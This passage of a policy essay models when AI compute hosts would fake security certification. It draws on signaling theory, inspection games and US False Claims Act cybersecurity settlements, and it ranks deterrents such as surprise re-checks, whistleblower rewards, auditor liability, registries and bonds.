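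Faking is harder to deter in the costly example. A host worth $50 million that faked its defences against spies would lose at most $51 million, while real defences would cost $100 million a year. It couldn't afford those for long, so the honest choice would be to go without the certificate. Customers with very valuable model weights should therefore ask how much a host has to lose as well as what it has promised.

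### Raising the cost of the fake

Remote attestation raises *F*, the cost of faking, because forging a chip's signed statement might take millions of dollars. If *F* is higher than *H* − *V*, faking loses money even if nobody exposes it.

That holds only for the claims the chip can support. Suppose $40,000 of the GPU cloud's $100,000 net cost is for running approved software, which customers can check by attestation, and $60,000 is for cameras, locks and staff vetting, which they can't. The provider now has to run the software honestly, but it can still fake the rest for $20,000 and save $40,000, so the threshold falls from 4% to 2%.

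### What a certificate signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when employers can use a qualification to judge ability they can't see. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

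The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *y*\* < 1, which means *y*\* > 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though the education in this example teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

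A security certificate works the same way. Suppose it brings a host $90,000 of extra profit. A careful host already has the controls and needs only a $30,000 audit. A careless host would have to spend $100,000 to comply honestly, so it either fakes compliance or goes without the certificate. Faking costs $20,000 up front, plus $2 million if the host is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 0.5%, faking costs $30,000 on average, the same as the careful host's audit. Both hosts then get the certificate, and a buyer can't tell them apart. If the chance is 5%, faking costs $120,000 on average, which is more than the certificate brings in, so the careless host goes without it.

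Making a certificate harder to get doesn't necessarily make it more informative. In Spence's example, raising the required education level *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each of the more productive workers another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. A longer security questionnaire can be worse, because a careful host has to find the true answers while a faker can invent them. A test that logs in to the cluster and looks for other customers' machines is better, because it takes little work for a careful host and a faker can pass it only by separating its customers.

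Spence assumed that workers look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Large clouds sell to the same customers year after year, so reputational damage makes up a large part of their *L*, while a new GPU cloud has much less reputation to lose.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

The condition treats the chance of exposure as fixed, but that chance depends on inspectors, who also respond to incentives. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, describe a simple game between a provider and an inspector. The provider gains *g* by cheating and loses *L* if caught. The inspector pays *k* for each inspection, which always detects cheating, and earns a reward *r* for each cheat it catches.

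| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Provider cheats | Provider gets *g* − *L*, inspector gets *r* − *k* | Provider gets *g*, inspector gets 0 |
| Provider complies | Provider gets 0, inspector gets −*k* | Both get 0 |

The game is stable only when each side is indifferent between its two options. The inspector is indifferent when the share of providers that cheat is *k*/*r*, and a provider is indifferent when the inspection rate is *g*/*L*. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If every provider complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, but providers would then start to cheat and the inspector would resume inspections.

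In the first example, *g* is $80,000 and *L* is $2 million, so the inspector checks 4% of providers. If an inspection costs $10,000 (*k*) and catching a cheat is worth $100,000 to the inspector (*r*), 10% of providers cheat. If lawmakers then double the penalty to $4 million, the inspection rate falls to 2%, but 10% of providers still cheat, because the share of cheats is *k*/*r*, which does not depend on *L*. In this model, reducing cheating requires making inspections cheaper or rewarding inspectors more. Doubling *r* would halve the share of cheats.

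Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the game for money in a Leipzig laboratory. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect the first half. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. Under the heavier fine, inspections fell less than the theory predicted, and thefts fell too. The theory predicted that inspections would drop from 83% to 20% and thefts would stay at 50%.

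According to Rauhut and Junker, the heavier fine worked because the players had limited ability to outguess one another. Companies with lawyers and years of experience may behave more as the theory predicts than people who play 30 rounds in a laboratory. An oversight body whose budget shrinks when it finds no violations could also drift towards the predicted result without anyone calculating it.

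The inspector can avoid this problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance, which game theorists call leadership. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, show that the idea applies naturally to inspections. At a rate of exactly 4%, a provider in the example gains nothing on average from cheating. If the inspector commits to 5%, the provider loses $20,000 on average by cheating, so it complies. With the rate fixed, doubling the penalty helps, because the inspector can't respond by inspecting less often.

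A scheme has to keep inspecting at the rate it committed to even after every provider complies, when each inspection looks like wasted money and somebody will propose cutting the budget. It can guard against this by writing the rate into its contracts and choosing which providers to inspect by lottery. It also should not use up its inspections early. In *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), an inspector who commits to a random schedule gets legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain. If a scheme has three inspections a year and everyone knows it used the last one in September, providers can cheat until January without being inspected.

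### What exposure has cost US contractors

The best public evidence on *L* comes from the US False Claims Act, which penalises contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor may be making such a claim if it bills an agency when it knows it has not met the contract's security terms. The Justice Department has used the law this way since 2022, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026). A private citizen can bring the case on the government's behalf and take a share of the money.

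| Company | Announced | Paid | Who exposed the problem, and their reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | A whistleblower |
| Raytheon, RTX and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering, $1.5 million |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Former executive, $1.9 million |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | July 2025 | $1.75 million | The companies themselves |
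| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A government assessment |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2.04 million | Former employee, $375,823 |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity, $2.35 million |
| Johnson Controls | November 2026 | $5 million | Former employee, $850,000 |

The ILC case matters most to hosts. The government alleged that ILC, an aerospace contractor, had another company store sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards, and that ILC lacked required security plans between 2018 and 2024. A contractor may therefore have to pay for its choice of host, which gives it a reason to read the host's audit report closely. ILC's parent, Ingersoll Rand, said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and had fixed it by October. The case was settled without an admission of liability.

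Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million over allegations much closer to fake certification (National Law Review, *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities*, 2025). The government accused it of selling systems with known weaknesses over seven years while falsely certifying that they met ISO and NIST standards (GRC Report, *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses*). Illumina did not admit liability either. The defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in a case concerning contracts with the Army and Air Force (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, 2025). The whistleblower said the company had inflated its own assessment score, SecurityWeek reports.

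LOGZONE is the only one of the eight that a routine re-check exposed. Government assessors scored its controls at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The alleged failures lasted almost four years. Any competent visitor would presumably have noticed controls that weak, so the delay was more because checks were rare than because LOGZONE hid the problem well.

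Liability can reach owners as well as the contractor. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* reports that Gallant, a private equity firm, settled alongside the contractor Aero Turbine, and that both got credit for cooperating. Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, joined a settlement over 29 contracts and subcontracts from 2015 to 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Cases like these weaken the protection that limited liability gives a small firm, because an investor with more to lose has a reason to check that the firm complies.

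The sums don't depend only on the size of the company. Honeywell's payment covered one network for less than four years, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). Johnson Controls' settlement covered contracts with several agencies for building systems, according to AiSeek's summary of the department's announcement, *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026).

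A Justice Department official said nine cyber settlements in the past year totaled $52 million, an average of $5.8 million each, according to McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*. They are a small part of the department's work under the False Claims Act, which brought in more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, when whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells counts only seven cyber settlements in 2025, so the totals depend on what one includes.

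Nobody can work out *p* from these cases, because nobody knows how many contractors are cheating. If 100 were cheating, nine settlements a year would mean a 9% chance of exposure, well above the threshold in the first example. If 1,000 were, the chance would be 0.9%, and faking would cost less than complying.

A settlement of a few million dollars is enough to make cheap controls worth having if exposure is reasonably likely. It is not enough in the costly example, where real defences cost $100 million. Even if exposure were certain, a host that paid $1 million to fake those defences and $13 million to settle would still be $86 million better off than an honest one.

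Hogan Lovells also notes that the government doesn't have to show a breach, which helps with model weights because a thief may leave no trace. But the law protects only government money, so it doesn't apply to a GPU cloud whose customers are all private companies that do no government work. A supplier that doesn't sell directly to the government may still be liable. Swiss Automation, a machining firm, paid over weak protection for drawings of parts it supplied to defence contractors, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The government alleged that the firm had caused false claims. A GPU cloud could face a similar argument if it supplies an inference company that sells to an agency.

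### Lost contracts and other penalties

For a large host, losing a customer could cost far more than any of these settlements. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the Colossus sites and can leave on 90 days' notice. Assuming for illustration that 40% of that payment is profit, one empty month would cost the owner $500 million. The owner could rent the machines to someone else, so the loss depends on how quickly it finds a tenant and how much the scandal lowers the price. When GPUs are scarce, the loss may be small.

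Private customers can also sue for breach of contract or fraud, though a cap on damages in the rental agreement may limit what they recover. Agencies can bar a dishonest contractor from future work. An insurer may cancel the provider's policy if the provider repeated the false claim when applying for it, as Travelers did with ICS. These losses tend to happen at the same time, and the provider may have no insurance to cover them.

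California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which a developer with $500 million in revenue could treat as a minor cost. The law will affect *L* mostly through publicity.

### How AI changes the calculation

A language model can write policies, meeting records and plausible logs in minutes. This raises the threshold only slightly, because faking was already cheap. If *F* falls from $20,000 to $1,000 in the first example, the threshold rises from 4% to about 5%. In the costly example, it rises from 19.8% to 20% even if faking becomes free.

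The bigger danger is that AI could reduce the number of people who have to know about a fake. Suppose each employee involved has a 1% chance a year of reporting it. With ten people involved, the chance that at least one reports it in a given year is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), which is high enough to make faking cost more than complying. If AI lets two people do the same work, the chance falls to about 2%, and faking costs less.

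AI can also help people detect faked compliance. One analysis of Delve's customers found identical sets of controls on 321 of 322 public security pages, according to Blake Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*. Shared controls are weak evidence of faking, but software could compare test results in the same way. Whistleblowers already use AI to search public data for False Claims Act cases, according to Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, which adds that more companies now face potentially false allegations. If AI raises the risk to honest providers as fast as the risk to fakers, it won't deter faking.

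SOC 2 reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't search them this way, but auditors can. Auditors can also compare a provider's logs with records the provider doesn't control, such as customers' own logs or the landlord's entry system. An AI model can generate a year of consistent fake logs, but they would also have to match these outside records.

Making real security cheaper would help more than any of this. If AI tools cut the cost of controls and auditing from $150,000 to $100,000, the threshold at which faking compliance costs more than complying falls to 1.5%.

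### Which levers would deter most?

If the GPU cloud in the first example has a 1% chance of exposure, faking compliance costs it $40,000 a year on average, while complying costs $100,000. The table ranks five ways to raise the cost of faking. The order is a judgement about AI hosts, because the assumed changes are guesses.

| Rank | Lever | Assumed change | Average cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
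| 1 | Surprise re-checks | An overseer re-checks 10% of hosts and catches half the fakes | $139,000 |
| 2 | Whistleblower rewards | Each of five insiders has a 1% chance of reporting, up from 0.2% | $118,000 |
| 3 | Auditor liability | A dishonest auditor charges $40,000 more to sign | $80,000 |
| 4 | Public registries | The chance of exposure doubles to 2% | $60,000 |
| 5 | Bonds | None for a host that can already pay $2 million | $40,000 |

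Surprise re-checks come first because they work whoever the customers are and don't depend on anyone's honesty. They also catch honest mistakes. In the Gujarat experiment, repeat measurements were one of the changes that made pollution auditors more truthful. But re-checks require a right to enter, which customers or the certifier would need to write into a contract before the host has anything to hide.

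**Whistleblower rewards** have the best record among US contractors, where insiders exposed six of the eight cases in the settlements table. Known rewards were 17% to 19% of the settlement. Insiders can see things that an inspector with a few days on site would miss, such as a shared password or minutes of a meeting that never happened. Rewards rank second here because most AI hosts sell to private customers and no similar law covers them. A certifier could offer its own reward, paid from fees, but a large reward would also attract weak claims that the certifier would have to investigate.

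Auditor liability makes a false signature expensive. If an auditor would owe $4 million once exposed, a 1% chance of exposure means an expected loss of $40,000, and the auditor will want at least that much extra to sign. But an audit firm with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so it would ask for only $2,000. Firms with the least to lose are therefore probably the most willing to sign anything. Edelman proposed that certifiers be liable for negligence in their worst mistakes, and noted that TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its seals. Heavy liability could also drive good auditors away from difficult clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, while ensuring that victims can still recover damages from someone.

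A **public registry** costs little to run, and it lets customers check scope, dates and withdrawn certificates. It also raises *L*, because every customer learns of a withdrawal at once. Edelman proposes that regulators require certifiers to publish complaints. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, insurers and others to fund public assessments of auditors' work. A registry that lists only the names of certificate holders would help little, because a fake certificate would appear beside the real ones.

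A **bond** is money that the provider forfeits if someone proves that it cheated. It ranks last for a large host and close to first for a small one. With a 10% re-check rate, faking still costs the host worth $300,000 only about $38,000 on average, because it has little to lose. If it also posts a $1.7 million bond through a surety company, faking costs it $139,000, which is more than complying would cost. At a fee of 2%, the bond would cost $34,000 a year. Honest hosts and fakers would both pay that fee, so it doesn't change the choice between complying and faking, but it would lead some small hosts to give up on the certificate. The contract would also have to name a neutral party to decide whether the provider cheated.

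None of these measures, at the strengths in the table, is enough to deter faking in the $100 million example, because a 6% chance of exposure is far below the 20% needed. In that example, an overseer could afford to inspect every year. An inspection that cost $2 million and caught half of all fakes would add 2% to the cost and raise the chance of exposure to 50%. It would deter faking only if the host stood to lose at least $198 million, so a developer would have to choose a host with that much at stake or withhold some of its payments until the inspectors had finished.
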